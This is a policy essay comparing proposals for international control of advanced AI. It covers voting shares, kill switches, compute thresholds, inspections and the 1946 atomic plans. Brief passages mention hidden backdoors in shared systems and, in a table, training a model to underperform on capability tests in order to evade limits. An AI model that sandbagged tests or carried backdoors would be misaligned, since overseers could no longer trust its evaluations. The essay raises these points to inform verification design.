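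### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's draft for Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" (January 2026), resembles Intelsat's temporary agreement more than the permanent one. It proposes nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

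A country's voting power depends on its equity, or ownership share, in the laboratory. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for states in good standing, meaning those that keep to the agreed limits on training. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries can vote.

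Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, and the eight other founders have just enough to provide them. But MacAskill does not specify whether shares without a vote still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for states in good standing carries votes. The American position depends on both answers:

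| Shares left out of the count | Shares counted | American share of the votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | No |
| 10 for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| 23 bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States alone would hold two-thirds of the votes if American technology companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on offer. If states in good standing have no votes, 12 points would be enough. Washington could encourage these purchases without breaking any rule.

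The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five others. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Its list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, limits on the values built into the AI, the release of model weights and amendments to the treaty. In the worst case, the United States could therefore amend the treaty alone and remove the other members' remaining protections.

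MacAskill presents the draft as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so this is probably an oversight. It is also easy to correct. The treaty could count all 100 shares whether or not their owners can vote, and include the requirement for six founders. Even with these corrections, the draft would give the United States more power than Intelsat's permanent agreement did:

| American powers | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | "Intelsat for AGI", corrected |
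|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 61% at first | 40% at most | 52% |
| Win ordinary votes alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Win major votes alone | No | No | No |
| Block major decisions alone | Yes | No | Yes |

Ordinary decisions could affect the race as much as major ones. Neither of MacAskill's lists of major decisions includes the budget or the start of a training run. The draft treaty does require two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets stronger safety measures for more capable models. But unless that policy also covered the timing of training runs, the United States could decide how fast the laboratory moved.

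MacAskill also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. Members would agree on permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. America's allies in Intelsat could count on a stronger position later because they expected to catch up. But a country that controlled the first AGI might be much further ahead after five years and have little reason to give up votes. The smaller founders would be safer if the American share fell automatically before AGI, for example when the laboratory first trained a model above an agreed level of capability.

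### Kill switches and divided keys

Votes give members little protection if one of them can seize the laboratory. In MacAskill's plan, half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with "kill switches". If technically feasible, developers would encrypt the model weights and distribute them in parts, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of six founders. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from taking full control once AGI exists.

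Cryptographers have a standard way to divide a secret like this. Suppose the key to the weights is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph, and each founder gets a different point on the line. One founder alone can't learn anything about the height, because lines through a single point can cross the edge anywhere. Any two founders can draw the line and find the key. If the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders can recover the key together, but five learn nothing about it.

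However, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. Some chips have protected areas designed to prevent this, but when Brundage described them around the end of 2024, they were too small for the models that companies sell. The divided key would therefore protect stored weights better than weights in use. The contractor's engineers would also know how to train a replacement model.

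MacAskill does not explain whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop a training run that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government in a trade dispute might threaten to do so. If six founders had to agree, the United States would need only three allies to block a shutdown. American soldiers at an American data centre could also try to disconnect the switch before anyone used it.

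These safeguards would still make a seizure more visible and more damaging to the United States, which would lose access to the half of the computing located abroad. But the draft treaty omits both the kill switches and the divided weights, so the founders would have to add them before signing.

### Merging companies step by step

Brundage proposes a single civilian project that begins with a few companies and countries and grows into the leading developer. Its members would start with security, since thieves could otherwise steal whatever they built next. Companies could share the power supply and guards of a large data centre while keeping their chips separate. They would then test one another's models for dangerous behaviour and agree on common rules for building stronger ones. They would wait until after that to combine their chips, engineers and secret methods to train much more capable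 systems. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world, mostly through weaker versions of these systems or controlled access to them.

Brundage suggests that one company commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second match it, and the first then raise its share to 3 per cent, so that no one has to take a large risk at once. Members could also sign conditional commitments, which take effect only when enough others have signed.

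Small contributions would build trust but barely affect the race. If five companies with equal compute each contributed 3 per cent of it, the joint project would have 15 per cent of one company's original compute, while each company would keep 97 per cent. The project would have more compute than each company had left only if each contributed more than a sixth. If each contributed half, the project would have five times as much as each company had left.

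The middle of this process could be awkward, because the race model suggests that a new competitor does most harm when it catches up with the leader. The companies would have less to fear from a project they partly owned. Even so, the plan would be safer if they agreed in advance on dates for larger contributions, so that the project did not spend years as just another equal competitor.

Brundage expects the merger to speed up AI development when members start to combine their capabilities. Each company knows methods that the others do not, and much of the members' compute used for safety research would move to training. Like MacAskill, he accepts this because a larger lead would let the project slow down when necessary.

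Brundage leaves the voting rules open, but he warns that a member with a secret project could vote to delay the shared one while its own caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have no stake in a competing project. They would need expert advice, and the members would have to accept their decisions even when billions of dollars depended on them.

### A laboratory shared by rivals

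MacAskill and Brundage both start with the United States and its allies, while Goldstein and Salib would include China from the beginning. They propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments channel their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally.

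They think a promise to share models would not be enough, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. If the joint laboratory were the best in the world, both countries would know they had access to the frontier, and neither could use AI to dominate the other.

Pooling researchers is the most direct attempt to remove the fear of being left out, but it does not fully solve the problem of trust. The United States or China could send good researchers to the joint laboratory and keep its best ones in a secret project. Each would have to be confident that the other had nothing better at home. Sharing a workplace would help, because the researchers would notice if famous colleagues never appeared, but they could not search another country's data centres.

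Equal compute would be even harder to arrange. Suppose the United States has 80 units of inference compute and China has 20. To make them equal, the United States would have to transfer 30 units to China or leave 60 unused. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China to keep an advantage, so equalizing compute would reverse its policy.

Some kinds of cooperation require much less of a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks of rival countries working together on safety. Their joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal national secrets, or let a partner hide a "backdoor", a concealed way into a shared system.

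They consider it easier to cooperate on verification and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or testing. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a developer used in a training run. A verification method need not help anyone train a better model. A partner might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance, but the designers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. Common protocols mostly consist of what experts already know, such as how to report accidents. Rivals could even agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing the weights themselves.

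Testing carries more risk because a technique that brings out a model's full ability can also improve the product. For example, researchers found that language models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. A shared computing cluster could support dangerous work as well as safety research, but Bucknall and colleagues note that a partner's progress would be easier to detect on a shared system than on a private one.

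By these standards, a joint US–China frontier laboratory is about the hardest form of cooperation possible, because it would deliberately advance the frontier and each country's experts would learn from the other's. Goldstein and Salib welcome this exchange because they want both countries to stay equal. The country that is behind has an obvious reason to agree, but the leader would have to value avoiding a race more than keeping its lead. Since American companies are still ahead, Washington would probably be harder to persuade than Beijing.

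A joint verification centre is a more realistic start. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements without sharing their weapons designs. An AI verification centre would take no chips away from companies, so it would not slow the race by itself. But it could make later promises to slow down easier to check, and a laboratory shared by rivals would probably not last without such checks.

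### One project as a centre of power and a target

Merging the leading developers would put enormous power in one organisation. Today a government or customer that distrusts one company can turn to another, and employees can leave for a competitor. With a single project, whoever controlled the directors, the computers or the model's instructions might control the world's most powerful technology. A monopoly might also innovate less and would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

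Brundage replies that the members can build AI in one place while sharing power over it widely. CERN does this with its particle accelerators, and governments impose duties on electricity companies that have local monopolies. But a very capable AI might help its operators outwit their regulator, which a power station cannot do. So besides formal votes, members would need to know who could change the model's behaviour, and staff would need a safe way to report misuse. Brundage's plan includes both, and provides for removing leaders where necessary. MacAskill's draft treaty would prohibit AI that is loyal to a single country or person.

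MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is a good argument for an international project over an American government monopoly, but a less convincing one for an international project over several well-regulated companies. MacAskill himself lists the concentration of power among his main worries in the second comparison. The checks also depend on the voting rules, since a coalition in which one member can rewrite the treaty provides few of them.

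Theft raises a similar problem, because a spy who broke into the project could take every developer's knowledge. Five separate companies, however, give spies five targets. If each company had a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model in a given year, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. Theft would be less likely with a single project, even if its own risk were 30 per cent. But a model stolen from the project would probably be more capable, so fewer thefts could still do more damage.

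Brundage hopes that a merged project would be better protected, because the best security engineers could all work on it. He would also divide secret methods among teams so that one spy or departing employee could not reveal everything. That division would make it harder for members to see what the project is doing. Government inspectors with access to every team could help, but they would become valuable targets for spies.

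Many checks could also make the project too slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues report that private companies are on track to overtake it. An AI project with the same problem would lose its lead to a less careful outside competitor. Members could limit this risk by requiring broad agreement only for dangerous steps and leaving routine research to the managers.

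The charter should make very large training runs and releases of weights easier to stop than to continue. With nine founders, it could require six to approve either step and allow any three to suspend it for 60 days while independent experts investigated. To prevent abuse, the three would have to publish their reasons and could not suspend the same project twice on the same evidence. The United States could then neither start a very large training run alone nor block a suspension, and no single small founder could hold up the project.

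## What limits would members accept on development outside the laboratory?

Good voting rules inside a laboratory do little to slow the race if its members keep training frontier models at home. An exclusivity clause is meant to prevent this, so that the laboratory replaces its founders' projects instead of competing with them. Without the clause, each founder also has a reason to keep its best engineers for its own project.

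The clause can be useful even if it does not stop every outside project. In the race model, the leader can choose complete safety once its lead equals the runner-up's enmity. After every open competitor has stopped, the runner-up is the strongest project that a member is hiding or a non-member is running. If the enmity is 0.5, the laboratory has to stay 0.5 ahead of that project. Keeping secret projects far behind is easier than preventing them altogether, but the laboratory would have to guess the size of its lead.

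### The atomic authority of 1946

Governments seriously discussed an exclusivity clause for atomic energy after the Second World War. In January 1946, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study how to control the technology. The committee's five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

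The consultants thought a ban policed by inspectors would fail. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concludes that competition between nations would encourage secret violations that no inspection system could reliably prevent.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would not need to judge anyone's intentions, because a mine opened by anyone else would itself be a warning, or "red light."

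The authority would also do its own research, even on atomic explosives. The consultants feared that an agency limited to policing others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers and would struggle to keep good scientists. States could still run research reactors, produce radioactive tracers and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was unsuitable for bombs.

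*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that nobody can denature fuel in this way, so the report's "safe" category rested partly on a technical mistake. An AI charter could contain a similar mistake. For example, if it let members release models after removing their dangerous skills, users might be able to train those skills back in.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the basic division, in which the authority would own or manage dangerous activities and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also move the line between the two as science advanced. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

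Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Offences would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing one of the authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect violators. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

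### Controls first or disarmament first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. All states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. States would punish violations under their own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would supervise compliance, both under the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it alone would have had to disarm.

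Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs last. The letter accompanying Barnard and colleagues' report stressed that the country would not have to stop making bombs when the international authority opened. It also estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb project. Washington therefore saw even the opening stage as a concession.

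Moscow saw it differently, because Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. In a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. If talks broke down after the survey, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know where the Soviet mines were. The disarmament the Soviet Union proposed carried the opposite risk, because a later breakdown would leave it with a secret bomb programme and no American bombs to fear.

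On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls it "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

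Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Many American leaders expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to defend Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

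On a more hopeful reading, some decisions could have gone differently. Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, though Acheson and Wallace thought doing so was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, other countries could respond, even by going to war, whether or not it had a veto. The Soviet position also softened. Documents described in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

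The evidence better supports the pessimistic reading. According to the same Wilson Center account, the documents do not show that Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable, and Zubok's scenario requires a different Soviet leader, not just a better negotiator. In 1957, governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) contrasts the two and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

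Zaidi and Dafoe think a nuclear bargain in 1946 would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The imbalance is smaller in AI, where Chinese developers are now much closer to American ones than Soviet physicists seemed to be then. But the order of concessions would still matter. China might have to reveal its chips, including any it had smuggled in, while the United States would lose more from a halt because it is ahead.

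Negotiators could pair these concessions. For instance, American companies could suspend their largest training runs for 60 days, starting on the day China opened its largest data centres to inspectors. If either side stopped cooperating, the other could stop too. The American companies would have lost at most two months of training, and China would have lost only some secrecy.

### Intelsat's duty to consult

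Intelsat's members accepted a much milder limit. The temporary agreement of 1964 ruled out regional satellite systems, and Forethought reports that the United States wanted to keep this rule in the permanent agreement. The other members won a compromise in which the permanent agreement still referred to a single global system, but Article XIV let members build separate systems if they consulted Intelsat first.

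A member planning a domestic satellite system had to consult Intelsat only on technical matters, such as radio interference. A member planning an international system for public telecommunications also had to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The members' assembly had six months to give its opinion, which was only a recommendation. These rules did not apply to satellites built solely for national security.

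This arrangement broke down in the 1980s. Eutelsat, a European organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983, and the Arab League's Arabsat followed in 1985. The United States reversed its position in November 1984, when President Reagan determined that private international systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest". The American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. The US government initially kept such companies out of the public telephone network, Intelsat's main business, but later relaxed the restriction.

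Another weakness of Article XIV was that its test applied to one new system at a time, so each could be found harmless even if ten of them together would ruin the joint system. An AI charter would have the same problem if each outside project were assessed separately.

A duty to consult could still help an AI laboratory. Six months' notice of a large training run would give other members time to object or offer the developer a place in the joint project. The leaders in AI are often only months apart, so the wait would put the developer at a real disadvantage. But after the wait, a determined member could go ahead, and an exemption for national security would cover the projects that rivals fear most.

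### A monopoly, a permit, a halt or shared research

The closest AI equivalent to the authority of 1946 is the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than 10^24 operations. Member governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs elsewhere, and would track AI chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those of 2023 and move on to stronger ones only after proving that they were safe. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

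In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) adds a middle tier below the cap, where companies could train models only after giving regulators evidence that the models were safe. He also wants regulators to practise emergency shutdowns, timing how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought is less strict. Members could train models using more than 10^27 operations outside the joint project if the project approved the run. They would also have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. This oversight is valuable because it concerns a specific danger rather than only the size of the training run.

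But the draft does not list these approvals, or changes to the threshold, as major decisions. The United States has a majority of ordinary votes, so it could apparently approve its own companies' training runs and refuse everyone else's. Under the draft, non-members also stay in good standing if they have "not themselves tried" to train above the threshold without permission, wording that might not cover a private company on their territory.

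The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, would stop development instead of pooling it. Under its draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research until AI could advance without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe applications.

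A halt avoids the quarrels over votes and ownership that a joint laboratory would bring. However, it gives up what the consultants of 1946 considered essential, an authority that is itself at the technical frontier. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need another way to learn what a dangerous new method looked like.

Plan A, proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), relies on shared research. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and every participating government can see the others' AI research and object to it. Companies have less reason to look for powerful new algorithms because they cannot keep them secret. Covert projects could also copy these algorithms, so regulators try to make progress depend on larger training runs, which are easier to detect.

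Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would probably reject those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Much as in 1946, each side judges the agreement by where it would stand if the agreement lasted and if it failed.

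### How a compute threshold erodes

Compute is convenient to limit because large training runs need many expensive chips. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an expert's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough of them for a frontier model. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year.

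If that rate continued, this is what would happen to a model that needs 10^27 operations today, assuming H100 chips that run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 days | 13 days |

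After two years, a group with 10,000 chips could build in under three months what the treaty had meant to reserve for the joint project, and would use only 3 per cent of the permitted compute. The compute requirement may fall more slowly than this assumes, but the older estimate of a tenfold fall every two years would still bring it down to 10^26 over the same period.

MAGIC's cap of 10^24 operations is much stricter, but it also becomes less effective over time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of that size in 2026 could achieve what took about 2 × 10^26 operations in 2023, which is more than the public estimates for any model released that year. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build.

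Both proposals let the institution change its threshold, but each reduction brings more companies and universities under the rules and gives inspectors more sites to watch. Members that benefit from the old threshold may also delay the vote. A charter could have independent researchers measure each year how much compute a standard level of ability requires. The threshold would then fall by the same proportion as that amount unless two-thirds of the members objected.

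The charter also has to define a training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^26 operations, pauses for a week and then adds another 9 × 10^26. Neither stage exceeds 10^27, but the total does, so the limit should apply to all the training that went into a model. The total should also include the compute used to train any larger model whose answers the developer used as training data. Otherwise a member could train the larger model in a country outside the treaty and distil it at home.

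### Limits on abilities, chips or research

Members could limit something other than the compute in each run:

| What the charter limits | What inspectors would check | How a member might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | Training records and chip use | Use better algorithms |
| Abilities | Test results | Train the model to do badly on tests |
| Chips held | Sales records, buildings and power use | Rent or smuggle chips |
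| Type of research | Projects, staff and publications | Work on a few computers under a harmless title |

A limit on models' abilities addresses the danger most directly, and better algorithms do not weaken the limit. But if inspectors test only the finished model, a spy may already have stolen the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues reject this approach because a model can improve rapidly during training. Testing at fixed intervals during the run would reduce the problem if inspectors could stop the run immediately.

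A limit on chips would also restrict the small experiments researchers use to discover better algorithms. But the same chips run AI services for customers, so a country that halved its stock to slow AI research might leave hospitals and businesses waiting for services they already use.

Limits on research are the hardest to enforce. The Baruch Plan could reserve research on atomic explosives for the authority because building a bomb also required rare materials, but an AI researcher may be able to test an idea on a handful of ordinary chips. Banning publication would slow the spread of new methods, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the remaining research was safe.

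Compute limits and capability tests work better together. Members could be required to report every training run above a compute threshold, set low enough to include many harmless runs. Inspectors would then test the reported models for a few dangerous abilities, and only models that passed could continue training. Reporting a harmless run would mean some paperwork and a short delay for the developer, whereas a high threshold with no tests could miss a dangerous model.

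### What inspectors could see

Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report on Baruch's speech, reported that Acheson's planners thought it almost impossible for a nation to hide the whole process from uranium mine to finished bomb. AI has no equally clear warning sign. A large data centre may serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night, so inspectors would have to find out what its owner was doing, a task the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless.

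A treaty could partly restore the "red light" by requiring members to register every cluster above a certain size. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation whatever its owner used it for. Inspectors could start at the chip factories, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. They would record each chip's serial number and later visit data centres at random to check that the chips were still there.

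Plan A is optimistic about checking compliance. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

The remaining 1 per cent could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips, which could perform 10^27 operations in about five months. They would probably belong to many owners, and a smuggler would have to bring them together and supply perhaps 300 megawatts of electricity. But a secret project with 10,000 chips would need only about 15 megawatts, which a large factory might use anyway.

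The summary of Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This is a good argument as long as the open projects keep advancing, but a complete halt would give a secret project years to overtake them. MIRI's agreement would therefore need stricter checks than Plan A, although Plan A's openness would give a secret project better algorithms to start from.

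At registered sites, inspectors could check how owners used their chips. A developer would save encrypted copies of a model at regular intervals during training, with a record of the training data. Inspectors would choose intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on their own chips and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. Inspectors could check chips that were supposedly serving customers by regenerating a sample of the answers.

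Interviews with engineers could reveal secret projects that inspections of machines miss. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists initially agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present, probably because they feared their own government. An AI treaty would need to offer engineers similar protection, as well as rewards for reporting a secret project. A sudden lack of published research can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb programme because leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

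Inspectors would not find everything. A spy can carry a model's weights on a few disks, and a new algorithm may exist only in a researcher's notes. Military data centres would be an even larger gap in inspections, because no army wants a rival to examine its computers. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this conflict between transparency and security as a basic obstacle to arms control. Inspectors could reduce the conflict by measuring only how much compute a military site used for training, without seeing the models or data, but the rival would have to trust the measuring device.

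### Breach and withdrawal

Governments may ignore violations that inspectors find. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises Plan A but treats conduct as a weaker point in it than technology. A charter should therefore settle in advance who decides whether a member has broken the rules and what happens if it has.

Baruch was right that speed matters, because a court that needs a year to rule cannot stop a forbidden training run that takes 80 days. The charter could let independent inspectors order a suspension of up to 30 days while a panel examined the evidence. The accused member would have no vote on the panel's findings. Compensating members for false alarms would make them more willing to accept such orders.

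Wallace's point about the veto also applies to AI, since no voting rule can force a great power to obey. The most useful penalties are therefore those that other members can impose by themselves. They could stop selling chips or chipmaking machines to the offender and cut off its access to the joint laboratory's models. The chip supply chain runs through several countries, so even the United States would feel such pressure from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. However, a state with a large stock of chips could hold out for some time.

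The charter needs to cover withdrawal as carefully as cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Three months is longer than the 80-day run in the table, so a state could prepare its data and chips legally, give notice and finish a dangerous model before the other members had agreed on a response. A notice period of at least a year, with all limits and inspections still in force, would give them more time.

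Plan A would also make the growth in compute reversible. If the agreement failed, each side could use remote "kill switches" to destroy the chips the other had installed since the agreement began. Alternatively, the United States could build data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. Either method would leave both countries with roughly the chips they had at the start.

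The consultants of 1946 tried to solve the same problem by spreading the authority's plants among countries. If the system collapsed, each state would keep the plants on its territory, and no state would have a decisive advantage. Both arrangements are meant to keep members from gaining by leaving, but neither can take back what a member has learned. A state that had learned its rivals' best methods would leave stronger than it arrived, so members should share the most valuable methods last. The charter should also require a departing member to give up its access to the joint models and repay any subsidies for chips.

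The charter must also say what the remaining members may do after a member leaves. Ending everyone's limits would let a single state restart the race by leaving, but keeping them unchanged might let that state overtake the others. A better rule would let the remaining members vote to speed up the joint laboratory while keeping the ban on separate projects, so that they would compete with the departing state but not with one another.

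## Why would the leading states and companies join, and what would outsiders get?

The states the laboratory needs most have the least reason to sign its charter. The United States would give up sole control of the best models, and China would give up its chance of overtaking. Kenya or Barbados would give up almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, but the promise would achieve little because neither could train one anyway. The charter has to offer the leaders something they cannot get alone and give everyone else a reason not to undermine it.

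### What the United States would gain

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought lists several benefits for Washington, starting with shared costs. Suppose a training run costs $1 trillion. Under his plan, states in good standing receive 10 per cent of the equity free, so the other shareholders pay for the remaining 90 per cent. The United States, which holds 52 per cent of the total equity, would pay about $580 billion, and the others would pay about $420 billion. This would be a large saving if the American government would otherwise pay for the whole run, but private investors pay at present, so the laboratory would be a new expense for the government.

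MacAskill also expects an international project to attract better researchers. Foreigners may hesitate to help build AGI that leaves their own countries powerless, and leading Americans may not want to work for a government project or put up with strict security. This is plausible, but American companies already recruit worldwide. The benefit would be larger if the US government had taken over the companies and their foreign staff had started to leave.

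A secure supply of chips is the most convincing benefit. The founders that make essential machines, materials and components could supply the project first, protect their factories against cyberattacks and refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. But TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which would not be a founder, and the United States can seek supply agreements without giving anyone a vote on its AI.

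How much American leaders value these benefits depends on what they expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will mostly care about cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they may accept much larger sacrifices to avoid a conflict over it. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that an international project is more likely if they hold the second. He therefore wants people to work out the project's details in advance, in case political opinion changes suddenly.

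### Pressure from allies

MacAskill suggests that smaller democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. They could then threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI".

The threat to withhold equipment is strong because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But chip factories could keep using the machines they have, so an embargo would take time to work. South Korea could apply pressure faster, because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and chipmakers need more of it for every chip they produce.

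But these countries depend on the United States too. ASML's machines contain American parts, and American troops help defend South Korea. So far Washington has used this dependence to make its allies restrict sales to China. An allied embargo on the United States is hard to imagine unless several countries act together and fear American AI more than losing American protection.

Market access is a more practical form of pressure, because governments can use it in small steps. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A total ban on American AI would hurt European hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Europe could instead require public bodies to buy only from developers that accept outside inspection. That would do Europe much less harm, so American companies would be more likely to believe the threat.

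A rival project is the weakest threat for now. EFAI, the new European laboratory, is far too small to be a credible threat, and a larger one would need American-designed chips. MacAskill also mentions threats to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China. A government that carried out either threat would endanger its own citizens and speed up the race it wanted to slow.

MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under his plan and would still control most decisions. This makes agreement more likely, but it also leaves the allies with little power to slow the project down.

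### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

The American administration opposes global rules for AI. At the United Nations on 22 September, President Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had offered an alternative, which Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as "innovation sovereignty", to be pursued through partnerships among free-market economies.

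However, the United States and its main rival, China, held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump also said in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. A narrow agreement on a shared danger, such as AI agents that break into computer systems, therefore looks more likely than joint ownership of a laboratory.

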